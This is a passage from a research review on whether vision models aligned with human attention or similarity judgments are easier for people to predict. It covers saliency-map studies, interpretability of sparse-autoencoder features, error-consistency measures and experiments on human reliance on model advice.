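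The likely reason is that many tasks do not depend on knowing where the model looked. To estimate a person's age, for example, people need to know what wrinkles imply, not where they are. On such tasks, a more accurate map would not help. This fits the results of Colin and colleagues, in which the choice of method mattered a great deal on huskies and wolves but made no significant difference on foxes.

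Newer work supports this reading but also limits it. In the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues, no participant predicted more than 75% of the labels correctly when the heatmap overlapped the true feature by 70% or less. So a heatmap's accuracy can matter when people need to know where the feature is and have no other way to find it. The task used artificial curves, so the size of the effect may not carry over to photographs. Baer and colleagues also found that people's ratings of an explanation tracked their performance only when the heatmaps were fully accurate, so asking people whether a map helped them would not reveal a misleading one.

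Their paper also describes an experiment by Kares and colleagues, who compared three attribution methods on ImageNet. Which method was best depended on whether they were judged by users' opinions, users' performance or automatic scores.

### Adding what the model saw to where it looked

Müller hopes that maps will help more when combined with concept-based explanations like those of *CRAFT*. Twenty-five of the 68 studies compared ordinary saliency maps with extended maps or other kinds of explanation, and ordinary maps did worse in 19 of them. Müller warns that researchers often design such comparisons to make a new method look good. Combining maps with concept-based explanations can also fail, as it did on the fox task.

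*When more precision is worse* (2026) tested whether people notice when a concept-based explanation suggests that a model has included a scene's background in its representation of an object. Participants did not seem to care whether it had. Someone who does not care that a model relies on the background has no reason to expect an error when the background changes, even if the explanation shows that reliance.

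## Comparisons between models that differ in human alignment

The most direct way to test whether alignment itself makes a vision model easier to predict would be to have people guess the outputs of a harmonized model and of an ordinary model with the same architecture. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how well people understand the internal features of different models, how well they predict other kinds of algorithm, and how well aligned models help them with a task.

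### Pointing at features and describing them

In 2026, Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B (2020) learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections for use in many tasks. DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025) learned from pictures alone, and CLIP (2021) and SigLIP (2023) learned from pictures with text. All except ViT-S are about the same size.

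A single unit inside a network often responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to get features with one meaning each. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity by adding up a few patterns from a large stock, and each pattern counts as one feature. The stock held 7,680 patterns for most models, and the autoencoder could use only 38 of them for each patch of an image. This limit pushes each pattern to specialise.

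The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's output for it. They used the same photographs for every model, so the features had comparable roles across models. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activate it strongly, heatmaps of where it responds in them, and a synthetic picture designed to activate it as much as possible.

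In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. The researchers scored the click against a heatmap made by hiding random parts of the photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let p_μ be the same share for a pixel of average value. The localizability score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

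s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click on the strongest pixel scores 1 and a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, where p_μ is the fraction of pixels below average, and this equals 0.5 only if that fraction is half. If a feature responds in one small spot, so that 80% of pixels are below average, random clicks would average 0.35. The scale therefore scores features with a concentrated response somewhat too low.

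In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure each description's plausibility, meaning how well it fits the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responds most. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched descriptions averaged 0.19. The researchers also measured agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the attention and practice checks.

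| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, but it had the lowest localizability and agreement, so people's confidence that they understand a model's features is a poor guide to whether they do.

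The ranking depends partly on which attribution method produces the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from six points to one, ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place. They conclude that the broad order holds, but the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.71, which is not significant with six models.

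### Six models are too few to rule alignment out

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that go with better understanding. Locality is the degree to which a feature responds in a small part of the image instead of across the whole scene. Coarse similarity measures whether a model agrees with people about broad likenesses, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine similarity concerns close cases, such as two species of butterfly. The table gives rank correlations across the six models, with the names of the collections of human judgments in brackets:

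| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Strategy alignment | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

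The six models in the table can be ranked in only 720 orders, so even strong rank correlations can arise by chance. If no models tie, a correlation must be at least 0.89 in either direction to reach the usual 5% threshold in an exact two-sided test. The next possible value, 0.83, has a p-value of 0.058. With that caveat, the table suggests that people understand a model better when it groups things as they do, and that whether it uses the same image regions as they do matters little.

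The correlation of 0.84 for coarse similarity is therefore fragile. It can occur only if some models tie, and it is so close to the significance threshold that two models swapping ranks could make it non-significant. Colin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.036, which matches a standard approximation for larger samples. They also tested 27 correlations in their main analysis without correcting for the number of tests. Six were significant, compared with one or two expected by chance, but the six are not independent because the three measures of understanding rise and fall together.

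The low correlation for strategy alignment (0.14) is weak evidence too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be as high as the one for coarse similarity. Researchers would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

Locality has the best support, because its correlation is high in both tasks even though the localizability score penalizes concentrated features. But Colin and colleagues computed locality from the same kind of heatmap they used to score the clicks. They also acknowledge that six models are too few to separate locality from coarse similarity, since the two may be correlated.

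Even a firm result would not show that people can predict a model's outputs. Someone may correctly point to the fur that activates a feature without knowing whether the model will answer "tabby" or "lynx", because the answer depends on how the model weighs that feature against many others. Participants may also have scored well by clicking on the main object. The instructions warned them that the feature might lie elsewhere, but no control group clicked without seeing the explanation, so it is unknown how much this raised scores.

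### An earlier comparison of nine models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) considered an idea similar to the claim about alignment. Models trained on larger datasets tend to make more human-like decisions, perhaps because they rely on more human-like features, so their units might be easier to interpret. They tested 767 individual units from nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet (2014) to ConvNeXt (2022).

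Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it strongly. When the examples were natural photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better with models whose decisions were more human-like or with more accurate models.

The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, and scores dropped sharply. When the examples were synthetic pictures, scores fell almost to chance.

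Colin and colleagues found another problem in 2026 when they replaced the images that strongly activate a unit with images from the middle of its range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The images that activate a unit weakly still showed what it does not detect, so participants could answer by elimination.

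In the original experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's baseline reverses their order, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own. Colin and colleagues measured baselines for only these two models, so unequal baselines could also obscure a link between human-like decisions and interpretability across the nine models.

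### Conspicuous features can distort alignment scores

Strategy alignment is only as reliable as the saliency maps used to measure it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether these maps show what a model has learned or just what stands out in the picture. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none.

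The networks used the watermark when it was a clue. Their score for telling the two animals apart (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common for both animals. If saliency maps reflect what a network has learned, the maps should give the watermark much more importance for these networks than for the others.

All five attribution methods tested gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. Across the three conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a clue or irrelevant during training explained only 2% or 3%. The attribution maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, as in earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues.

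The animal faces and vehicle fronts that ClickMe players prefer are often conspicuous too, so two models with different strategies could produce similar maps and receive similar alignment scores. Measurement errors like this tend to push correlations towards zero, which is another possible reason strategy alignment did not correlate with people's understanding in the six-model comparison.

Clark and colleagues studied only one kind of convolutional network, and their five methods did not include the plain gradient, which harmonization targets. Harmonization greatly changed the maps of the networks it was applied to, so training can affect such maps. But a higher alignment score does not prove that the model's decisions now depend on the regions people use. To check this, researchers can cover those regions and measure how the output changes.

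### Varying alignment on purpose

None of these comparisons used models that differed only in alignment. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, chose their algorithms to vary it, though the algorithms ranked social media posts instead of classifying images. They proposed that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions:

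- **Available:** the concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind. Ranking posts by likes is available, but ranking them by their share of commas is not.
- **Compact:** the algorithm's behaviour forms a single idea. People can combine likes, views and retweets into "engagement", but not into likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views.
- **Aligned:** someone who applies the concept gets the same results as the algorithm. Ranking by likes with random noise added is not aligned.

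The researchers recruited 1,250 people and assigned each to one of 25 algorithms, which covered every combination of the three conditions. Participants studied a feed of political posts that the algorithm had ranked, without being told how it worked. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

People's predictions matched the algorithm's output 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other twenty, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest match among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other twenty was 61.6%. Some complex algorithms were predictable, including a neural network that rates toxicity and a language model that judges writing quality.

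Alignment alone was not enough for people to predict the ranking, because they first had to find the right concept. Ranking by the number of first-person pronouns is compact and aligned, and anyone who knew the rule could apply it, but people tended to look for familiar explanations. When likes, views and similar counts played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants still believed they did. Prediction match was 97.5% among people whose description fully matched the real rule. In the conditions that met all three criteria, 61% of participants gave a description that matched the rule closely or completely, versus fewer than 1% in the other conditions.

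The regression also found no significant benefit from alignment alone. The estimates imply a match of about 48% for algorithms that met none of the conditions and 58% for those that met only the alignment condition. That difference could be due to chance, but the data do not rule out a modest benefit.

The finding that alignment is needed follows partly from the study's design. Popowski and colleagues made several algorithms unaligned by adding random noise, which nobody can predict however well they understand the concept. They also decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions, and tested people on pairs of posts from opposite ends of the ranking, where the right answer is clearest.

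In this theory, alignment means agreement in results, whereas strategy alignment means agreement about image regions. A model could use the same regions as people and still fail all three conditions. Conversely, the husky and wolf classifier used the background, unlike people, but its rule was compact and easy to apply once someone thought of snow. Saliency maps may have helped so much on that task because they made people think of snow.

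Popowski and colleagues suggest that people can predict what an accurate cat-or-dog classifier will output, because it meets all three conditions. But people could do so just by naming the animal, which would not help them foresee a mistake. Popowski and colleagues note that predicting errors has different requirements from predicting behaviour in general, and often requires some knowledge of how the algorithm works internally.

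### Aligned and ordinary versions of the same network

Researchers can better isolate the effect of alignment by training two versions of one network. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared harmonized models with ordinary ones that had the same architecture and training data. The harmonized models were more accurate on the learning tasks on average, but only some of them matched human behaviour more closely. Harmonization therefore does not reliably make a model's behaviour more human-like outside the task it was trained on.

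A different kind of alignment, with people's similarity judgments, had a large effect on how well people could classify images using examples picked by a network. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained one ResNet-18 (2015) only to classify images, and another to classify images and match people's judgments about which of two pictures looks more like a third. For each test image, the network picked the most similar training image from each of two categories. Participants saw both examples but not the network's answer, and classified the test image themselves.

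| Source of the examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random choice | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Network trained on similarity judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

On butterflies and moths, the ordinary network's examples were worse than random ones. The network distinguished the categories well, but the pictures it treated as similar did not look similar to people and apparently misled them. This supports the view that agreement with people about similarity matters. The evidence is stronger than a correlation across six models because the researchers changed the training. But participants were trying to name the true category, so the experiment does not show whether they could have predicted the aligned network's answers, let alone its mistakes.

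Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, came closer to testing alignment of image regions. They used two versions of a DenseNet-121 (2016) detector of computer-generated faces, one trained in the ordinary way and one also trained to focus on regions people had marked. More than 1,200 people judged whether faces were real, first alone and then with a detector's answer, its saliency map, or both.

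People were right about 56% of the time without help. Neither detector's maps improved accuracy, even though the human-guided detector's maps were closer to the regions participants marked. Seeing only the detector's answer raised accuracy to 59% with the ordinary detector and 61% with the guided one.

The extra two points may not come from alignment, because the guided detector was also more accurate. On one subset of images it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary detector. When Boyd and colleagues substituted made-up answers that were right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rose to 63% with no change in alignment. The results on agreement are also inconsistent. People agreed with the guided detector more often than with the ordinary one in one analysis (60% versus 50%), but slightly less often on the subset (55.8% versus 57.3%). Most importantly, participants judged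 the faces and never had to predict the detector's answers.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use forward simulation with pairs of networks that differ only in harmonization. Fel and colleagues have already trained such pairs for VGG16 and ResNet50, using the same settings and schedule for the ordinary and harmonized versions, and confirmed that the ordinary versions matched published performance.

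Each pair needs a third version, because any extra penalty might change a network in ways that have nothing to do with people. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) used such a control, comparing a vision transformer tuned on records of where people look with an untuned one and one tuned on shuffled records. Only the real records produced a much stronger preference for living things. For harmonization, researchers could train the third version on ClickMe maps that belong to other images. If people predicted this version as well as the harmonized one, the benefit could not come from the human content of the maps.

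Participants would see a photograph without a saliency map and predict which label the network will give it and whether that label will be correct. The label options should include the true label, the network's answer and several plausible alternatives. A separate group should name the photographs themselves, which would show how much of any benefit comes from belief projection.

Both questions are needed because people can predict a wrong answer without realising it is wrong. If harmonization makes failures easier to foresee, people should expect more errors on the photographs the network gets wrong, but not on those it gets right.

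Harmonization can change accuracy, so the researchers would have to report correct trials and error trials separately. If the error trials used only photographs that every version misclassifies, they would leave out the errors that harmonization removes or creates, so a second set should sample each version's errors at random.

The experiment could also show saliency maps to half of the participants. Comparing the two groups would show whether an aligned model is easier to predict without maps, and whether seeing its maps makes people more confident in it when it is wrong, as Yang and colleagues' theory implies. Testing people before and after practice would show whether any advantage lasts once they have learned how the ordinary network tends to behave.

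The experiment could be fairly small. To detect a rise in prediction match on error trials from 33% to 43%, researchers would need roughly 370 guesses for each network, or about 20 people making 20 guesses each. In practice they would need more, because guesses by the same person or about the same photograph are not independent. The number of networks would limit the conclusions more than the number of guesses. A result from one pair might reflect a quirk of those two networks, and the networks harmonized in 2022 are old, so the test should cover several architectures and at least one recent model.

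## Measurements of whether models and people fail on the same images

Someone with no experience of a vision model may still expect it to fail on pictures they find hard themselves. This works only for failures that the model shares with people, because they won't expect errors on pictures they find easy. Researchers can measure how many errors are shared, without asking anyone to make predictions, by giving people and models the same pictures and comparing their mistakes. Such data exist for dozens of models.

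### Error consistency

The usual measure comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*. They took Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, and applied it to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here p_obs is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means the observers agree no more often than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

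Suppose a person is right on 90 of 100 images, a model is right on 80, and they agree on 80:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. The person's errors help predict the model's, because the model fails on half of the images the person gets wrong but on only 20% of all images. But if the person predicted that the model would fail on exactly the ten images they get wrong themselves, five predictions would be right and five would be wrong. They would also miss 15 of the model's 20 failures, which fall on images the person gets right.

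If a person makes ten errors on 100 images and a model makes 20, they can share at most ten. If they share all ten, they agree on 90 images and κ is about 0.62, the highest value these accuracies allow, but half of the model's errors still fall on images the person gets right. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ can reach 1 only when both observers are equally accurate. If exactly one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 no matter how many the other makes.

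They also interpret κ, for two equally accurate observers, as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other while answering the rest independently. So if a person and a model both have error rate e, the person also fails on a share e + κ(1 − e) of the images the model gets wrong. This formula can convert published κ scores into something closer to a measure of how well people can predict a model's errors.

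### The first comparisons

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 standard convolutional networks on ordinary photographs, outlines, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair".

On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50 (2015), and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet (2012). If each observer had been wrong on a quarter of the images, a person would have failed on about 50% of the images that another person got wrong, but only 30% of those that ResNet-50 got wrong. Chance alone would give 25%. The networks agreed with one another far more. The κ between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S (2019), which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, was 0.711.

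*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most sets, but they still failed on different images than people did. On five sets, including sketches and blurred pictures, more accurate models made errors that more closely resembled people's. CLIP (2021) came closest. On the other twelve, where models were more accurate than people, the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's.

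Training data often affected which images a network got wrong more than its architecture did. On outlines, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had a κ of 0.68 after training on the same photographs, while two copies of ResNet-50 had a κ of only 0.10 when one had trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles. On silhouettes, the difference almost disappeared. Harmonization keeps the photographs and adds information about where to look, so it is hard to tell from these results whether the method would change a network's errors much.

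More recent scores are higher but still far from 1. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images for testing models trained on huge web collections, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. If a person and a model each misclassified a quarter of the images, the person would also misclassify 36% to 59% of the images the model got wrong.

### What can raise the score without shared strategies

Error consistency is a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images, its 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 data. When they reanalysed those data, people were still more consistent with one another than with any model. But each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so there is only weak evidence for most claims that one model errs more like people than another. They recommend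 using at least 1,000 images, hard enough that observers get about 75% right.

Differences in accuracy also distort comparisons of κ. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so the κ between them can be higher than the κ between a person and a much less or more accurate model. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that this effect explains at least part of the low human–model scores from 2020.

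The worked example shows why this matters for harmonization, which can raise accuracy. Suppose training corrects four of the model's errors, all on images the person gets right. The model now errs on 16 images, and κ rises from 0.23 to 0.30 even though the model and the person still share only five errors. The person would miss fewer of the model's failures, but only because the model makes fewer errors.

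*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring the test images makes most classifiers' errors more consistent with people's, without any retraining. The paper attributes the high consistency score of Imagen, an image generator that researchers had used as a classifier, to a resizing step that blurs its input. One explanation it offers for the effect of blurring is that people also lose fine detail when they see a picture only briefly. If so, part of the gain reflects the 200-millisecond viewing limit, and a person who can study the picture for longer may find the blurred model no easier to predict.

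Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had themselves warned that a high κ does not prove that a model and a person share a strategy. A shared strategy requires similar errors, but different strategies can also produce them, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods.

### How the answer changes with distortion

Most of this work averages over images of very different difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) separated images by difficulty in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. They reused the 2021 human data for 14 kinds of image and tested 31 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP (2022), which learn from images with text.

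A blur setting and a noise setting have no common scale, so the researchers placed every condition on one scale according to how much it hurt human accuracy:

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l is the average of ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) across people, for distorted (d) and undistorted (u) pictures, and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted ones. The researchers excluded the most extreme of the four groups of conditions, in which people were only guessing, because random errors can't be matched except by chance.

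Besides error consistency, they measured misclassification agreement, which applies kappa to the labels that two observers give to images both get wrong. Someone who knows that a model tends to fail on the same images as they do can expect it to fail on an image they find hard, but to predict its answer they also need to make the same mistakes. The two measures can differ widely. When the researchers severely lowered the contrast, people agreed strongly on which images were too hard but much less on what they mistook them for.

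Xu and colleagues ranked models by their agreement with people, divided by the agreement between people in the same condition. Under moderate distortion, the errors of vision-language models and convolutional networks were more humanlike than those of vision transformers. Under strong distortion, convolutional networks fell behind both other groups, and their error consistency with people dropped almost to zero for heavy blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. People may therefore be able to use their own difficulty with an image to predict a convolutional network's errors fairly well under moderate distortion, but hardly at all under strong distortion.

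These families also differ in their training data, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of design. Xu and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict a model's behavior, although they write that a model with human-like errors is "more predictable and interpretable".

### Images on which robust models disagree

Researchers can also search for mismatches between models and people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to keep their answer when an attacker changes the pixels slightly. Earlier work found the gradients of such networks more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks, which suggests some resemblance to harmonized models.

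The researchers compared four of these networks in pairs. For each pair, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people each saw a share of the resulting 1,008 images, chose between the two labels for each image, and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each image.

The images have no true label, so error consistency does not apply, but the results show how often people would be right if they expected the network to answer as they would (belief projection). On images built to target a given network, people's choices matched its answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as coin flips. The majority vote of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the choices were not random.

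The average of 50% follows from the design, because every image set two networks against each other and each participant had to side with one of them. The experiment could have shown that one network matches people better than its rivals, but it did not. In a simulation, a network whose answers reflected people's judgments scored about 86% on the images that targeted it.

Participants' choices matched the targeted network only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time even when they were certain of their answers. Agreement was no better on images that all ten participants had labelled the same way.

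Results were less extreme for networks that the search had not targeted. Reznik and colleagues tested another 17 robust networks on all the images. These networks matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not match people significantly more or less often. The images came from a search for disagreement between networks, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher. Still, the result suggests that a network can resemble people in one respect and draw category boundaries in different places. The researchers did not measure strategy alignment, so it is unknown whether networks with more human-like saliency maps matched people more often.

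### Training a model on people's mistakes

The most direct way to make models share people's errors is to train on those errors. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) did this with four small vision-language models from 2026, including Qwen3.5-4B. One copy of each model learned from the labels people had chosen for each picture in the 2021 data, including the wrong ones, and another copy learned from the correct labels. Each training run left out one kind of image (blurred pictures, noisy pictures or sketches) for testing. Four models, three kinds of left-out image and three random starts gave 36 comparisons.

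Training on human choices raised error consistency on the held-out kinds of image in 19 of the 36 comparisons, and the other 17 were inconclusive. However, training on correct labels gave clearly better accuracy in 22 comparisons, while training on human choices did so in only two.

Hou then tested the models on data from a separate experiment, in which 145 people had labelled 4,800 distorted pictures. When a person had made a mistake, the models trained on human choices gave the same wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than those trained on correct labels. But across all answers, the models trained on correct labels predicted people's choices better in 29 comparisons, with seven uncertain.

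So training can move a model's particular mistakes towards people's, and a little of the effect carries over to new people and pictures. But the test measures only whether the model repeats human errors. Someone who wants to foresee the model's failures also needs to anticipate its errors on pictures that people get right, and there may be many of these. A model could repeat more human mistakes and still make just as many others that surprise people.

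### Does strategy alignment raise error consistency?

No study found for this report directly measures whether harmonizing a network makes it fail on the same images as people. The nearest evidence comes from *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024), which compares 42 existing models. It tests whether the similarity between saliency maps and ClickMe maps correlates with other scores, including behavioural ones based on the 2021 data. Map similarity did not correlate significantly with any of them.

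This result is evidence against a strong link, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Ahlert and colleagues tested many pairs of scores and set a strict threshold to avoid false positives, so with 42 models a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to pass. The models were also far from independent, since 13 were variants of MobileNetV2 (2018). None of the 42 was a harmonized model. If ordinary training produces only a narrow range of alignment, comparing ordinary models provides little evidence about what happens when a penalty more than doubles alignment, as it did for the ViT of Fel and colleagues.

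A direct test would take little work, because the human answers from 2021 are public, along with software for scoring new models against them. Researchers could run the harmonized and ordinary versions of each network on the same images and compare their error consistency with people. They would need to report confidence intervals and the number of errors each version shares with people, so that readers don't mistake higher accuracy for greater similarity to people. They should also report misclassification agreement, since a network that relies on the same parts of an image as people do might give the same wrong answers more often without failing on more of the same images.

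### From shared errors to foresight

Even a clear rise in error consistency would not show whether people can foresee more of a model's failures, because people who make the same mistake as the model without noticing won't expect the model to be wrong. A person may also hesitate over an image, name it correctly, and rightly suspect that the model will fail. Error consistency counts that case as a disagreement, even though the person anticipated the failure.

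The viewing conditions are another obstacle, because a person checking a model's work can usually look at a picture for as long as they like, rather than for 200 milliseconds, and the picture is often clear. Even in the brief-glimpse experiments, people were right on about 96% of unaltered photographs. With so few human errors, most of a model's failures on such pictures must be on ones that people get right, unless the model is just as accurate as people.

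A model with low error consistency can still be predictable, because people can learn how it behaves. In an experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people learned this for a question-answering model. In one by Colin and colleagues, they learned it for a classifier that used the background to tell huskies from wolves.

Comparisons across models are only correlational, because models differ in several ways at once. CLIP's errors are more like people's than those of most networks of its time, but CLIP is also more accurate on altered images and was trained on far more images. If people turned out to predict CLIP better, any of these differences could be the reason.

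Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by having the same people do both tasks. Participants would name what each picture shows and rate how hard it was, then predict in a later session whether a given model would get it right. If people can foresee a model's failures because they make the same errors, those whose mistakes best match the model's should also predict its failures best. The ratings would show whether they do so by noticing which pictures they find hard themselves.

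## Experiments on deciding when to rely on a model

People who oversee a vision model have to decide, for each image, whether to accept its answer or use their own. Predicting the model's errors should help them, but resembling the model might not, because a person and a model that fail on the same images cannot correct each other. Experiments on this question have varied which cases a model gets wrong, how regular its errors are, and how its confidence relates to the user's. None of the experiments described here varied strategy alignment, so they provide only indirect evidence about harmonized models.

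### What shared errors cost

Suppose a person and a model each misclassify 20 of 100 images, and there are only two possible labels. The person sees the model's answer and makes the final choice, keeping the answer if the two agree. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and the person has to decide which.

| Errors they share | Both right | They disagree | Final score if the person always picks the right answer | Final score if the person flips a coin |
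|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 12 | 72 | 16 | 88 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 96 | 80 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |

Chance would produce four shared errors, so the third row corresponds to an error consistency of zero. Sharing more errors lowers the best possible score, but making different errors helps only if the person can tell which of the two answers is right.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied this trade-off with images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who sorted 4,800 noisy pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks, from AlexNet (2012) to DenseNet161 (2016), classified the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

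A person paired with a network could outperform both two people and two networks, even when the person or the network was the weaker judge. This was because the person's and the network's scores for the possible labels were less correlated (about 0.4) than those of two people (about 0.7) or two networks (0.65 to 0.75).

For two labels and two equally accurate judges, the formula for a pair's accuracy reduces to

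pair accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) × √(2 / (1 + ρ)))

Here p is the accuracy of each judge alone, ρ is the correlation between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the pair is right 82% of the time at a correlation of 0.7, 84% at 0.4 and 88% at zero. If a network became as similar to a person as another person is, the pair's accuracy would therefore fall by about two percentage points.

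Harmonization can also raise accuracy, which might make up for this. If the correlation rose from 0.4 to 0.7 while the network's accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, the general version of the formula still gives about 84% for the pair. The person would then add only half a percentage point to the network's own accuracy. It is unknown whether harmonization raises the correlation.

The advantage of mixed pairs appeared only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve just by always accepting advice from a system better than they are, so a harder test is whether the team outperforms both the person and the system.

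Steyvers and colleagues conclude that advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment", and note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that work the way people do. However, their study used a formula to combine the answers, while an overseer has to decide without one.

### Advice from a system that errs as people do

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to machine advice. They used three yes-or-no tasks: judging whether a face belongs to someone over 21, whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years, and whether a speed dater wants to see their date again. First, 305 people answered 50 questions on one of the tasks. From these answers, the researchers learned which questions most people get wrong.

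The researchers then created the advice by changing some of the correct answers. "Human-like" aids were wrong on the questions people find hardest, "anti human-like" aids on the questions people find easiest, and a third kind at random. Within each task, the aids were equally accurate, at either the level of a human majority vote (60% to 76%) or 84%, so "human-like" refers only to which questions they got wrong.

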